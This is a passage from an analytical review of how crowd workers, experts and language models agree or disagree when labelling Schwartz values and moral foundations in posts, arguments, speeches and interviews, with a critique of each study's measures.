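The crowd's answers must be quite noisy, given the three seconds per question. The 2025 definition of subjectivity also makes small amounts of noise look important. Suppose all four annotators would agree about every argument if they made no mistakes, but each independently gives the wrong answer 5% of the time. At least one of them would then differ from the others on about 19% of the arguments, all of which would count as subjective. Homayounirad and colleagues acknowledge that differences between annotators can be hard to separate from noise. The most predictable student in the Dutch study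 was the one who knew most about values, which also fits the noise explanation, although that is only one person.

Still, better training couldn't remove all the disagreement. The person who made the multi-party argument may have had equality or effectiveness in mind, or both, and the sentence doesn't show which. Training could teach every annotator to choose Achievement, which would raise agreement without showing that the argument appeals to that value. The crowd workers were also asked what *might* justify the argument, so both annotators could be right.

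Asking the same annotators again a few weeks later would help separate slips from differences in interpretation. Someone who pressed the wrong key probably won't do so again, but someone who connects political competition with equality will probably choose the same label. Annotators could also explain their labels, and others could judge whether each explanation makes sense. To study confusion, researchers would also need to record which value each person chose instead. If annotators who omit Universalism: concern consistently choose Benevolence: caring, and defend that choice when asked, the cause is more likely an unclear boundary between the categories than haste.

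## Ordinary readers rating the same social media posts

Researchers need many people to read the same texts to distinguish careless answers from consistent ways of reading. In a study published in its final form in May 2026, Epstein and colleagues had 1,079 people in the United States rate posts from X, formerly Twitter. Each person read 30 posts from a set of 5,211 and rated how strongly each post expressed each of the nineteen values, from 0 to 6. Typically, six people read each post.

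No rating is treated as correct, so the data can show that readers disagree about two values but not which value is being mistaken for the other.

### Groups first, then values

According to an earlier version of the paper, *Measuring Value Expressions in Social Media Posts* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025), the posts came from a separate group of 281 X users, who installed a browser extension that copied posts from their feeds. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, filtered out posts that were incomprehensible or unsuitable. The researchers then used GPT-4o's value ratings to choose posts so that rarer values would appear more often than in real feeds.

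The raters practised on four made-up posts and could not continue until they gave the right answers. They then took a qualifying test on four posts that clearly did or did not express Self-Direction: action or Face, and needed two correct answers to pass. If each post was a yes-or-no question, someone guessing at random would pass 11 times out of 16. The test also covered only two values, so passing it is weak evidence that a rater understood others, such as Humility.

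Rating 19 values in each of 30 posts would take a long time, so readers first said whether a post expressed a broad group of values, such as Conservation, and saw the individual values in that group only if they said yes. If they said no, the data contain a 0 for every value in the group.

Suppose a post says, "Lock your bikes, everyone. Mine went from outside the library this morning." One reader thinks the warning is kind, opens Self-Transcendence, and rates Benevolence: caring at 4. Another opens Conservation and rates Security: personal at 4. The first reader might have agreed that the post is also about safety, but never saw that question because they didn't open Conservation. Their rating for Security: personal is recorded as 0, just as it would be if they had considered the value and rejected it.

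The branching therefore probably exaggerates disagreement between groups. It understates disagreement within a group, because a reader who opens Self-Transcendence sees Benevolence: caring and Universalism: concern together and can rate both highly. In the Russian study, where models had to choose one main value, half the errors fell on neighbouring values. The ratings of X posts can't be fairly compared with that result, because the questionnaire makes it easy to accept two close values and to miss a distant one.

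### How little readers agree

For each pair of readers of a post, Epstein and colleagues ranked the nineteen values by each reader's ratings and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is 1 if the orders are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated. They did the same to compare readers with models.

| Comparison | Mean rank correlation |
| --- | --- |
| A reader and GPT-4o without adaptation | 0.165 |
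| Two readers | 0.201 |
| A reader and the average of the other readers | 0.260 |
| A reader and GPT-4o after fine-tuning | 0.294 |
| A reader and the personalised model | 0.334 |

These figures are low even though the readers had training. Homayounirad and colleagues found that readers disagreed about arguments too, so the informal style of posts can't be the only reason for the disagreement.

Epstein and colleagues call their measure extremely conservative. In their example, two readers of a post each rate one value 1 and the other eighteen 0, but they choose different values to rate 1. The readers agree on seventeen of the nineteen ratings, yet the correlation is −1/18, or about −0.06. If both readers rate every value 0, they agree perfectly, but the correlation is undefined and the pair is left out of the average.

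Low ratings also have a large effect on the rank correlation. Suppose two readers both give Benevolence: caring a 6, and one of them also gives three other values a 1. Those three values rank above the remaining fifteen for that reader, and the rank correlation falls to 0.54. An ordinary (Pearson) correlation, which uses the ratings themselves, would be 0.96. The researchers say their results are qualitatively similar with Pearson correlations, so the order of the rows in the table is more trustworthy than the size of the numbers.

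For studying confusions, though, the near-empty example is less unfair than it looks, because two readers who each find a single, different value in a post disagree completely about what it expresses. They both give the other seventeen values a zero mostly because a short post can't express every value.

Averaging alone can explain why people agree with a model more than with each other. Comparing two readers involves the quirks of both, while comparing a reader with a good estimate of the average involves the quirks of only one. If readers' ratings were a shared signal plus independent noise, a model that captured the signal exactly would correlate with a reader at roughly √0.201, or 0.45. Both adapted models are well below that, so they don't necessarily understand the posts better than people do.

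GPT-4o also rated all nineteen values at once, without branching. When a reader skipped a group of values, the model could still rate the values in it 1 or 2, which lowers the rank correlation. Fine-tuning used the average human ratings of 600 posts on which readers agreed most. This may have taught the model which groups people tend to skip, as well as how they understand the values.

### Disputed values and rarely seen ones

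The researchers also measured the average distance between each reader's rating of a value and the mean of the other readers' ratings. The table compares this distance with how often readers saw the value at all. "Selected posts" are those that GPT-4o had rated at least 4 for the value.

| Value | Distance from other readers | Mean rating, selected posts | Mean rating, other posts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
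| Benevolence: caring | 1.62 | 2.55 | 1.24 |
| Humility | 1.62 | 1.43 | 1.35 |
| Benevolence: dependability | 1.51 | 1.87 | 1.24 |
| Universalism: nature | 0.74 | 3.08 | 0.47 |
| Power: dominance | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Security: personal | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.21 |

A small distance between readers' ratings does not show that they understand Power: dominance and Security: personal in the same way. If nobody sees a value, everyone gives it a 0 and the distance is 0. Suppose one reader out of six gives a value a 3 in one post out of ten, and all other ratings are 0. The average distance is 1.0 for that post and 0.1 overall, although no two readers found the value in the same post.

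The last two columns show that readers rated Security: personal three times as high in posts where GPT-4o detected it as in posts where it didn't. Readers and the model therefore seem to identify it similarly, even if it rarely comes up. For Power: dominance, the rating was only about a quarter higher, so its small distance probably hides a lot of disagreement about which posts express it.

Humility is the only one of the nineteen values for which readers didn't rate the posts GPT-4o had selected significantly higher than the others. In posts that GPT-4o had not selected for the value in question, Humility had the highest mean rating of all nineteen, while experts used it less than any other value in the ValuesML corpus. That corpus contains news sentences rather than posts, but a reversal this large suggests that ordinary readers mean something different by "humility" than the experts do.

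One post in the study says, "Not all disabilities are visible!" All its readers agreed that it strongly expresses Universalism: concern and does not express Tradition, but they were divided over Humility. Some saw it as a reminder to be humble about judging strangers, which fits the everyday meaning of "humble". The researchers' prompt for GPT-4o defines Humility more strictly, in terms of one's own insignificance in the larger scheme of things, which has little to do with the post. Epstein and colleagues consider both readings valid. Only one is valid under the stricter definition, which is why some researchers let trained experts set the standard.

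### Do readers see their own values?

The eight values that people saw more often if they held them more strongly themselves were:

- Self-Direction: thought and Self-Direction: action
- Stimulation
- Achievement
- Power: dominance and Power: resources
- Security: personal and Security: societal

Schwartz's theory classes nine of the nineteen values as mainly about oneself and ten as mainly about others or society. All eight values in the list except Security: societal are mainly about oneself. The list doesn't include Humility or any of the Benevolence or Universalism values, so projection does little to explain why readers disagreed about Humility, Benevolence: caring and Benevolence: dependability, the three values on which their ratings differed most.

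"Projection" is also only one interpretation. Someone who cares about money might read wealth into a post that has nothing to do with it, or might notice a reference to wealth that others miss. Either would produce the same correlation, and the data can't distinguish them without a reference label.

Republicans were more likely than other readers to see Hedonism, Stimulation, both kinds of Self-Direction, Humility and Universalism: nature in a given post. Tradition and Security were not among these values. Epstein and colleagues suggest that the differences may reflect cultural and political divides. Age made no detectable difference, except for Conformity: interpersonal.

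The branching may have turned one difference into several. Hedonism, Stimulation and the two kinds of Self-Direction are usually placed under Openness to Change. If Republicans were more likely to say that a post expressed Openness, they would see all four values more often and rate them higher on average, even if they understood each value as Democrats do. Some of the eight projection effects could arise in the same way.

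### What 25 questions reveal about a reader

If readers differ in stable ways, their answers about some posts should help predict their ratings of others. To test this, Epstein and colleagues asked everyone 25 extra questions after the main task, each about one value in one post.

The researchers chose the questions in a smaller study, in which 51 people rated the same 30 posts on all nineteen values. This gave 570 combinations of a post and a value. They subtracted each combination's average rating from each person's rating, leaving only the differences between people, and used principal component analysis to find the main dimensions along which people differed. For each of the first 25 dimensions, they took the combination that stood out most and made it a question.

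The 25 dimensions account for 86% of the variation. Since 51 people can differ along at most 50 dimensions, 25 is half the maximum. Readers evidently don't fall into a few types, such as those who see power everywhere and those who see kindness everywhere.

The personalised model first uses the fine-tuned GPT-4o to predict the average reader's rating for all nineteen values. For each value, a separate random forest, which averages many decision trees, then combines these predictions with one person's 25 answers to predict that person's rating. The forests typically relied most on the predicted average rating for the value in question, so the post's content still mattered more than the individual reader.

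The mean correlation rose from 0.294 to 0.334. Some of that gain probably comes from stable differences between readers, but the forests had other advantages. They were trained on the ratings of 3,000 posts, compared with 600 for the fine-tuning, and could use the predictions for all nineteen values to correct the model's systematic errors. A forest trained without the 25 answers would isolate their contribution, but none of the five comparisons in the table includes one. Dobrinoiu and colleagues' experiment with five students similarly leaves unclear whether the extra information describes the reader or the text.

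The personalised model was tested on new posts, but it had already learned from the same readers' ratings of other posts. It may do worse for new readers.

Even a real gain would not show that readers confuse particular values. If a person answers generously whenever a question mentions Humility, a random forest can learn that label preference without learning anything about which value the person would otherwise choose.

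### Looking for substitutions

Epstein and colleagues' appendix gives some hints about which values get confused with each other, though they publish no confusion matrix. Two case studies quote readers' explanations.

One post was a warning about a strong solar storm. One reader saw concern for others in it, because the author was sharing useful information. Another reader, who wrote about the beauty of the northern lights, saw Humility and Universalism: nature. The first reader responded to the act of posting, while the second responded to the storm itself.

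In the other case, a football player thanked his fourth-grade teacher. One reader saw Benevolence (both caring and dependability) in the thanks, and another saw Achievement in the player's success. Benevolence and Achievement belong to opposed groups on the value circle, so an overlap between neighbouring definitions can't explain this disagreement. The post contains both success and gratitude, and the readers disagreed about which was more important. The researchers say they saw many disagreements like this.

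The 25 calibration questions offer another clue, because the researchers picked them for how strongly they divide readers. Several posts appear more than once, with different values:

| Post | Values that divided readers |
| --- | --- |
| Getting out the good plates for the holidays | Stimulation; Hedonism |
| Announcing an interview with a hedge fund founder | Achievement; Power: resources |
| Telling pro-Palestinian users not to be antisemitic | Benevolence: caring; Universalism: concern; Tradition |
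| A Christmas message about the birth of Jesus | Benevolence: caring; Tradition |

The first three rows contain familiar pairs of neighbouring values, including two that the language models often confused in the Russian texts. Another question is whether a post about a law that gives Korean American veterans access to health care expresses "devotion to the welfare of ingroup members". The answer depends on whether veterans are part of the author's group. The same uncertainty made the village in the flood example hard to label.

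These posts don't prove that readers see one value in place of another, since those who see Stimulation in the plates might be the same people who see Hedonism. The full ratings could settle this by showing, for each pair of values, whether readers who rate the first unusually high for a given post rate the second unusually low. The branching would interfere with this check for values in the same group, since opening the group tends to raise both ratings.

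### A language model measured against the crowd

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same ratings to validate a labeller for sorting people's feeds by value. The labeller is GPT-4o, given definitions of the values and two worked examples. On about 4,500 posts with at least four readers, its ratings differed from the readers' average by 0.95 points, while individual readers' ratings differed from the average of the other readers by 1.07 points. On a measure that gives more weight to large errors, the figures were 1.45 and 1.74.

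This looks better than the correlation of 0.165 for GPT-4o without adaptation. The definitions and examples may have helped, but so did the measure. Most ratings are low, so a labeller that gave every value a 0 would also be close to the average reader, and the actual labeller may be no closer. The all-zero labeller's error would be exactly the mean human rating. For Power: dominance, that is between 0.37 and 0.47, according to the averages in the earlier table, while the actual labeller's error is 0.60. Over all nineteen values, the mean human rating would reach 0.95 only if GPT-4o had strongly marked roughly three to five values in a typical post, which seems high.

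According to the article, the labeller did worse than individual readers on Stimulation, Hedonism and Achievement. But its table shows the labeller doing better on Hedonism, and worse on Security: personal (an error of 0.63 against 0.46). Since readers rarely saw Security: personal, an error this large means that the labeller often found it where the crowd had not. The questionnaire may have caused some of the gap, because readers who never opened Conservation could not rate Security: personal.

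The labeller also gives a value 0 when a post contradicts it, whereas Epstein and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to count a value whether the post supports or opposes it. One of the labeller's worked examples, which describes civilians with white flags who are afraid of snipers, is scored 6 for Benevolence: caring and 0 for Security: personal.

In a more practical test, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues showed 141 people two versions of their own X feed, the usual one and one sorted by a single value, and asked which contained more of that value. Participants chose correctly 76% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They were right 90% of the time for Benevolence (caring) and 87% for Humility, although only 15 people saw a feed sorted by Humility. Readers who disagree about single posts can apparently recognize these values in a feed of twenty posts. For Conformity (interpersonal), participants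 did no better than chance.

However, the test can't show whether people confuse close values. A feed sorted by Universalism: concern probably contains more kindness than an ordinary X feed, so people might also have recognized it as a feed about Benevolence: caring. Asking people to tell apart feeds sorted by two neighbouring values would be a much harder test, and would show whether readers recognize the labeller's distinctions.

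### Sixty-seven values

A longer list of values should make disagreement more likely. In *Agree to Disagree*, Pretnar Žagar describes an exercise for a University of Helsinki project in which colleagues labelled 140 parliamentary speeches that mention AI. They could give each speech zero to three values from a list of 67. Two groups of 20 speeches, in Finnish and Slovenian, had more than one annotator. Agreement on the Finnish speeches was fair by one measure, but all the other scores were poor.

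Two annotators who understand a speech identically may pick different words for it, because the list has near-synonyms such as compassion and empathy. The number of possible label combinations is a less convincing problem. Pretnar Žagar calculates that the rules allow 50,184 of them, which gives two people about a 0.002% chance of choosing the same one. But that figure assumes they choose at random, and the scores give credit for partial matches.

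Her other explanations would also apply to a short list of values. One annotator assigned no value to 7 of 20 speeches, while another found values in most of those seven. The annotators were also unsure whose values to label. In one British speech, a member of parliament who hates driving defends driverless cars against colleagues who enjoy it. She may value convenience and they may value autonomy, but both sides could claim independence.

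The exercise doesn't show how much of the disagreement comes from the length of the list, because nobody labelled the same speeches with a shorter one. In the ValuesML corpus, merging nineteen values into ten raised agreement only a little, so the number of categories may matter less than it seems. The exercise also couldn't show which values people confuse, because 67 values make 4,422 directed pairs, far too many for 40 speeches to cover.

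In *Poking the LLMs*, Pretnar Žagar also ran an older GPT model ten times on the 20 British speeches. Its answers hardly changed between runs, but only eight of its labels matched the human annotator's. It used six of the 67 values, and four of those made up nearly all its answers, which suggests a strong preference for a few labels.

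## Expert coders compared with language models on posts and interviews

Two projects from 2026 compare language models with trained experts instead of ordinary readers. One uses posts as short as two words from VKontakte, Russia's largest social network, and the other uses two-hour interviews.

### From 7.5 million posts to ten scores

In *Detecting Basic Values in A Noisy Russian Social Media Text Data*, Milkova and Rudnev (2026) aimed to measure how often VKontakte users express each of Schwartz's ten values. They collected the public posts that a random sample of users wrote between 2007 and January 2025, and filtered out most of the posts before looking for particular values.

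| Stage | Posts left |
| --- | --- |
| All public posts | 7,498,657 |
| At least two words, with Cyrillic letters | 5,561,547 |
| No spam or posts by organisations | 3,583,536 |
| Expresses some value or is about politics | 1,105,085 |

GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, then judged 20,000 posts of the kind that passed the last filter. It answered five times whether each post expressed each of the ten values, with the posts in a different order each time. For each value, the researchers labeled a post 1 if at least four of the five answers were yes, 0.6 if three were, and 0 otherwise. They trained a much smaller model, XLM-RoBERTa-large, to predict these labels and ran it on all 1.1 million posts.

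This classifier's published macro-F1 is 0.83, but that average includes its score for recognising that a value is absent, which is easy when most posts lack it. For values that are present, its F1 is 0.71 against GPT-4's labels and 0.53 against the experts'. GPT-4 also scores 0.53 against the experts, so training the smaller model on GPT-4's labels lost little accuracy.

### Experts, crowd workers and ChatGPT

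The filter for posts that express any value came from a comparison that the team first published in 2023. Three experts, three crowd workers and three runs of ChatGPT (then based on GPT-3.5) judged each test post, and the researchers compared each group's majority answer.

| Group | Agreement within the group (κ) | Precision against experts | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experts | 0.53 | | | |
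| Crowd workers | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| ChatGPT | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.65 |

ChatGPT gave almost the same answers each time it was run, but it agreed with the experts no better than the crowd workers did. It often found values in advertisements and stock inspirational phrases. The crowd workers tended to overlook values in posts about politics, pride in one's children and enjoyment of life.

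The researchers trained the filter on ChatGPT's labels, except where the crowd workers unanimously saw no value. This removes some of ChatGPT's false positives, but it can also teach the filter to miss values that the crowd workers overlooked. Judging by the published totals, this may have happened with political posts. The filter selected about 29% of them, the same as its share of all posts, although one would expect politics to involve values more often than most topics. After experts had reviewed the filter's output, the researchers added a separate filter that brought in political posts.

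### Agreement value by value

Experts checked GPT-4's labels in two rounds. In the first, three experts considered one value at a time and answered yes or no for 200 posts per value. In the second, three other experts read 1,000 posts and could assign any of the ten values to each.

| Value | Experts, one value at a time (κ) | Experts, all ten values (κ) | GPT-4 against experts, all ten (F1) | Classifier against experts, all ten (F1) |
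| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-Direction | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Stimulation | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Hedonism | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Achievement | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Power | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Security | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Conformity | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Tradition | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Benevolence | 0.23 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
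| Universalism | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.34 |

(For Stimulation and Security, the published kappa in the second round equals GPT-4's F1 to three decimals, so a copying error is possible.)

The experts' average agreement rose from 0.30 in the first round to 0.49 in the second. An expert who is asked only about Benevolence has to decide how much kindness is enough for a yes. Seeing all ten values lets experts compare Benevolence with the alternatives, which may help them choose the same value as their colleagues. But the two rounds also used different experts and posts, so the format may not be the only reason for the rise.

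In the first round, GPT-4 assigned values about twice as often as the majority of experts did. When the majority of its five answers was compared with the experts' majority, its recall averaged 0.89 and its precision 0.44. For Universalism, its recall was 1.00 and its precision 0.19, so it found every post in which most experts saw Universalism, but for each of these it also assigned the value to about four other posts.

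The opposite happened with the 1,000 short Russian texts, where the models rarely chose Universalism. In that task they could choose only one of ten values, while here they could say yes to Universalism without ruling out any other value. The models and texts also differed, but rarely choosing a label in a single-choice task evidently doesn't mean a model will rarely apply it when answering yes-or-no questions.

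Milkova and Rudnev suggest that when an expert answered no, they may have had a related value in mind. The first round can't show whether this happened, because it didn't record alternative values. For Conformity, the experts agreed with each other barely more often than they would by chance, so it is hard to say that GPT-4 was wrong about it.

Asking GPT-4 five times only slightly reduces its excess labels. Of the posts where it found Universalism all five times, a majority of experts found it in only 29%. The answers did partly reflect disagreement among experts, since GPT-4 found a value more consistently when more experts had seen it. However, a graded label based on repeated answers measures how much one model varies between runs, so a bias that makes GPT-4 find a value in every run produces a label of 1.

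### Are groups of values easier?

When the researchers merged the ten values into four higher-order groups, GPT-4's F1 against the experts rose from 0.53 to 0.64. They conclude that many disagreements are between values in the same group. This is probably true, but F1 would have risen anyway because a group occurs in more posts than a single value does. A labeller who assigned a category at random to the right number of posts would have an F1 of about 0.10 for a category that occurred in 10% of posts, and about 0.30 for one that occurred in 30%.

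The experts gained less on kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. Their overall kappa rose from 0.60 to 0.61, and the plain average over categories rose from 0.49 to 0.56.

Another Russian project, which labelled social media posts in 2023 and 2024, shows a much larger difference. Its trained classifier reached an F1 of 0.753 for groups of values but only 0.274 for individual values. However, the project used its own hierarchy of 105 values, so its groups aren't Schwartz's four, and its individual values require much finer distinctions than a list of ten.

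Confusion within groups may not be the main cause of that drop either. A prompted language model, Qwen 2.5 14B, had almost the same F1 as the trained classifier for groups (0.739) but 0.537 for individual values. If values within a group were impossible to tell apart, Qwen's F1 should have dropped as far as the classifier's. Unlike Qwen, the classifier had to learn each value from labelled examples, and its F1 rose almost in proportion to the number of examples. With 105 categories, many probably had too few.

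### The tilt towards Openness to Change

Milkova and Rudnev then looked at the posts where GPT-4 and the experts chose no groups in common. In most of these, GPT-4 had chosen Openness to Change. The last column below shows the results of applying Chetvergov and colleagues' fixed-margin null model to the published counts.

| Experts' group | Posts | GPT-4 chose Openness instead | Expected from the totals |
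| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-Transcendence | 592 | 60 (10.1%) | about 57 |
| Conservation | 314 | 31 (9.9%) | about 37 |
| Self-Enhancement | 145 | 12 (8.3%) | about 10 |

GPT-4 replaced Openness with another group in only 14 of 335 posts, so its errors are strongly skewed toward Openness. This looks like a general bias rather than difficulty separating Openness from a particular group, because GPT-4 replaced each of the other three groups with Openness at about the same rate. If closeness on the value circle were the cause, Conservation posts should have been the least affected, because Conservation is opposite Openness.

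The smaller classifier learned the same tendency to choose Openness, assigning it to 16% of the Conservation posts and 12% of the Self-Transcendence posts. The models that labelled the short Russian texts also overestimated Openness.

The researchers found three themes among the mismatched posts:

- **Health.** Experts read posts such as "I follow a healthy lifestyle" as Conservation, assuming a fear of illness. GPT-4 seemed to see fitness or self-improvement.
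- **Exhaustion and crisis.** Experts saw people trying to hold on to some stability. GPT-4 probably saw a chance for personal growth.
- **Attachment.** Experts read a wish for a heart-to-heart talk as Self-Transcendence, while GPT-4 seemed to respond to the language of reflection and change.

The researchers guessed what GPT-4 "saw" from its labels. In the health example, the experts are guessing too. The writer of the post doesn't say whether they fear illness or enjoy running, and a rule that health counts as Conservation would make the experts agree without settling that question. The second theme is harder to defend as an alternative reading. In one of the posts, the writer says they don't want to live at the moment, and nothing in the post suggests an interest in growth.

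This bias could account for most of the gap between Stimulation and Security in the project's results for Russia. The classifier finds Stimulation in 23.5% of the posts and Security in only 10.5%, while in Russian surveys Security ranks much higher than Stimulation. Milkova and Rudnev point out that people don't necessarily write most often about what is most important to them. But in the first expert round, GPT-4 assigned Stimulation about 3.4 times as often as the experts did, and Security about 1.6 times as often. Dividing the two shares by these ratios would leave both values at roughly 7%, though this correction is crude because the ratios come from 200 posts each.

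Similar doubts apply to Universalism, which the classifier often finds together with Security (r = 0.36) and Tradition (r = 0.33). The researchers suggest that in Russia, concern for humanity relies on institutions such as family and religion, and they cite posts that call for peace while praising national defence. They may be right, but GPT-4 supplied the training labels and applied Universalism very liberally, so it may have added the value to patriotic posts in which the experts would see only Security. The experts' labels for the 1,000 posts could show whether these values also occur together when people do the labelling.

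### Revising the prompt after studying the errors

In a second paper, from June 2026, Milkova and Rudnev compare a model's labels with the experts', look for patterns in the mistakes, rewrite the prompt to correct them, and repeat. They report that this reduces wrong attributions and brings the labels closer to the experts'. They accept that a post can have several plausible readings, but argue that definitions from the theory can rule some of them out.

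The researchers also turn recurring errors into rules about which posts an expert should check. For the errors in the first paper, an expert might check every post that mentions health and has an Openness label. This is a sensible use of expert time, and it suggests that the researchers don't expect a better prompt to remove every confusion.

A fall in wrong attributions doesn't by itself mean that a model distinguishes two values better. GPT-4's main fault in the first paper was assigning too many values. A stricter prompt could reduce that for all ten values at once, but it could also reduce recall. A narrower instruction might replace one error with another. If the prompt said that wanting to be healthy is Security, a model might apply this to someone who writes about the joy of running a first marathon. Researchers could find out which confusions became rarer by counting them for each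 pair of values before and after the change, on posts that weren't used to write the new prompt.

*Value Faces* (2026) gives such a before-and-after count for a different kind of error. Its language model, Gemma, rated how much the author of a chat cared about each value. A rating of 1 meant that the author rejected the value, and −1 meant that the chat contained no evidence. Gemma kept giving a 1 to values that hadn't come up. When the researchers told it to use 1 only for concrete evidence of rejection, the number of 1s across the same 245 conversations fell from 767 to 359. The count doesn't show how many of the remaining 359 were correct. This error was easy to fix because the prompt had left a rule unclear. Telling Security from Self-Direction in a post about health is harder because it requires a judgement about the author's motive.

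Research on text labelling more generally is less encouraging. According to Caltech, improved prompts corrected only 34.8% of the errors models made without them, and errors made with high confidence were especially hard to correct. GPT-4's unanimous answers about Universalism may be errors of this type. The correction rate also excludes any right answers that became wrong under the new prompts, so the net improvement could be smaller.

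### Naming three values after a two-hour interview

In interviews, the difficulty is instead telling which values matter most, because almost anyone who talks for two hours about their life will touch on most of the ten.

*Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?* (Kostina, Dikaiakos and colleagues, 2026) studied 12 interviews with people in China about their hopes, anxieties and ambitions and the social issues facing their families. Translators put the interviews into English. Six experts, including anthropologists, economists and investment specialists, independently marked the most prominent of 58 values, which the researchers then mapped to Schwartz's ten. A majority vote produced three main values for each interview. Agreement among the experts was fairly low (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.389).

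Four openly available language models did the same task with four different prompts. They read each interview once as a whole and once in segments of about 5,000 tokens (a few thousand words), then combined the results from the segments. The table gives average scores out of 100. The ranking score is rank-biased overlap, which gives the most weight to the top places.

| Reader | Overlap (F1) | Ranking |
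| --- | --- | --- |
| One expert, against the other five | 58.2 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 56.6 | 37.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52.1 | 34.7 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 50.3 | 30.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 24.9 | 17.9 |

When both lists contain three values, F1 is the share of values they have in common. A typical expert shared about 1.75 of three values with their colleagues, and Qwen3 shared about 1.7 with the experts' majority. Picking three of the ten values at random would give an F1 of 30 on average, so the DeepSeek model did worse than chance. It may often have failed to produce a usable list, since the researchers had to rerun it when its output degenerated.

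Kostina and colleagues call the experts' score the human ceiling and say that models approach it, but 12 interviews are too few to show precisely how close they come. Qwen3's scores have a standard deviation of about 26 points, so if that mostly reflects differences between interviews, its average is uncertain by about 7 points either way. It would be more useful to compare the models with someone who names the same three values for every interview. If most of the interviewees cared about, say, Security, Benevolence and Achievement, that person might also score close to the experts without reading the interviews.

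### Why the ranking is worse

Suppose the experts rank Benevolence first, Achievement second and Security third, while a model ranks Security first, Benevolence second and Achievement third. Both lists contain the same three values, but their first choices differ and their top two share only Benevolence. A model can get the set right by identifying all three values as important to the person, but to get the order right it also has to judge which one outweighs the others when they conflict, which the person may never have said.

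All four models named Security much more often than the experts did. If they also tended to rank it first, this would lower their ranking scores a lot but their overlap scores only a little. Kostina and colleagues consider two possible reasons the models named Security more often: they noticed something the experts missed, or their training biased them.

The interview questions are another possible explanation. People asked about their anxieties will talk about things that could go wrong. A model that responds to how often a subject comes up would then choose Security, while an experienced interviewer might discount worries that the question prompted. The models' tendency to choose Security is nearly the reverse of the VKontakte result, where GPT-4 replaced Conservation, the group that includes Security, with Openness. Language models therefore don't seem to have one fixed bias that could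 be corrected for in the same way in every study.

Each extra mention of Security also pushes another value out of the top three. The published totals don't show which one, but the individual lists could. If a model and the experts agree on two of the three values, the model has replaced one of the experts' values with another. Identifying that substitution doesn't require a rule for matching missing values to added ones, as it would in ordinary multi-label data.

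Two attempts to improve the models' results had mixed success. A prompt that imitated the experts' method by starting from the 58 specific values did worse than the plain prompt, especially on segments. Combining three models' lists raised F1 by about 9.5 points over the individual models' average. But that average includes DeepSeek's poor scores, and adding 9.5 to it gives only about 55.5, slightly below Qwen3 alone. For ranking, the same calculation gives about 40, better than any single model but well below the experts' 52.

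### When experts and models are unsure

Kostina and colleagues also asked whether models and experts are uncertain about the same values. They measured expert uncertainty by how much the six experts disagreed with each other, and model uncertainty by how much a model's answers changed between prompts.

| Reader | Typical variation | Correlation with experts' variation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experts | 0.252 | |
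| Llama | 0.147 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3 | 0.202 | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek | 0.254 | 0.31 |
| Mistral | 0.280 | 0.38 |

The researchers describe Llama and Qwen3 as overconfident because their answers varied less than the experts'. But the experts' answers came from six people with different backgrounds, while each model's answers came from the same model given reworded prompts. By this measure, a model whose answers never changed would be extremely overconfident, even though it is usually desirable for answers to stay the same when the wording changes slightly. The DeepSeek model's answers varied almost exactly as much as the experts' but were worse than chance.

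The correlations are a better test because they show whether the uncertainty falls on the same values. They are modest, and may still overstate the agreement. If neither the experts nor a model ever chose Hedonism for an interview, its variation would be zero for both, which would raise the correlation. Leaving out the values that nobody chose would show whether a model's uncertainty falls on the same difficult cases as the experts'.

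### What a longer text can settle

In an interview, the man who wrote the post about a healthy lifestyle might explain that his father died at fifty and that he has feared illness ever since. The experts' reading of the short post would then be correct. Or he might say that he likes feeling strong, which would support something closer to GPT-4's reading. A longer text can state the missing motive, so it should reduce errors from guessing.

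But he might add that he has a young daughter and wants to be there when she grows up. The same habit then serves both his own safety and his daughter's welfare, and even a reader who understands this must decide which comes first. More text also brings in more values. In the VKontakte study, GPT-4 and the experts disagreed more on longer posts. The interview experts didn't agree especially well either, though their task was too different to compare the figures directly.

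Even a long text may not cover every value. In *AI and My Values* (2026), a language model inferred people's values from their casual conversations with it, and did worse on values that had never come up. Participants then compared the model's chart of their values with one based on a standard questionnaire, without knowing which was which, and 75% preferred the questionnaire's. The questionnaire covers every value, including any that didn't come up in conversation.

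Experts could measure what additional text contributes by labeling short excerpts from an interview, then labeling them again after reading the whole transcript. Any disagreements that disappeared would have come from missing information, and any that remained would be about which value matters most or where one definition ends and the next begins.

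## Confusions among moral foundations

Most of the studies so far sort texts by Schwartz's values, whose circular order predicts which values readers will confuse. Moral Foundations Theory has no such order, so it offers a way to check whether confusion depends on one. The theory traces moral judgement to five kinds of intuition, called foundations, each with a virtue and a vice.

| Foundation | Virtue and vice | What it concerns |
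| --- | --- | --- |
| Care | Care, harm | Kindness, and the suffering of others |
| Fairness | Fairness, cheating | Justice, rights and reciprocity |
| Loyalty | Loyalty, betrayal | Standing by one's own group |
| Authority | Authority, subversion | Respect for legitimate leaders and for traditions |
| Purity | Purity, degradation | Keeping the body and sacred things from contamination |

(Some researchers call the last one Sanctity.)

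Respect for tradition and obedience to leaders both count as Authority among the moral foundations, so a reader can't confuse them as they can confuse Tradition with Conformity in Schwartz's scheme. Other confusions can still occur under different labels. A reader who interprets a demand for equal access as a story about charity mistakes Universalism for Benevolence in Schwartz's terms, and would mistake Fairness for Care here.

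### Tweets and Reddit comments

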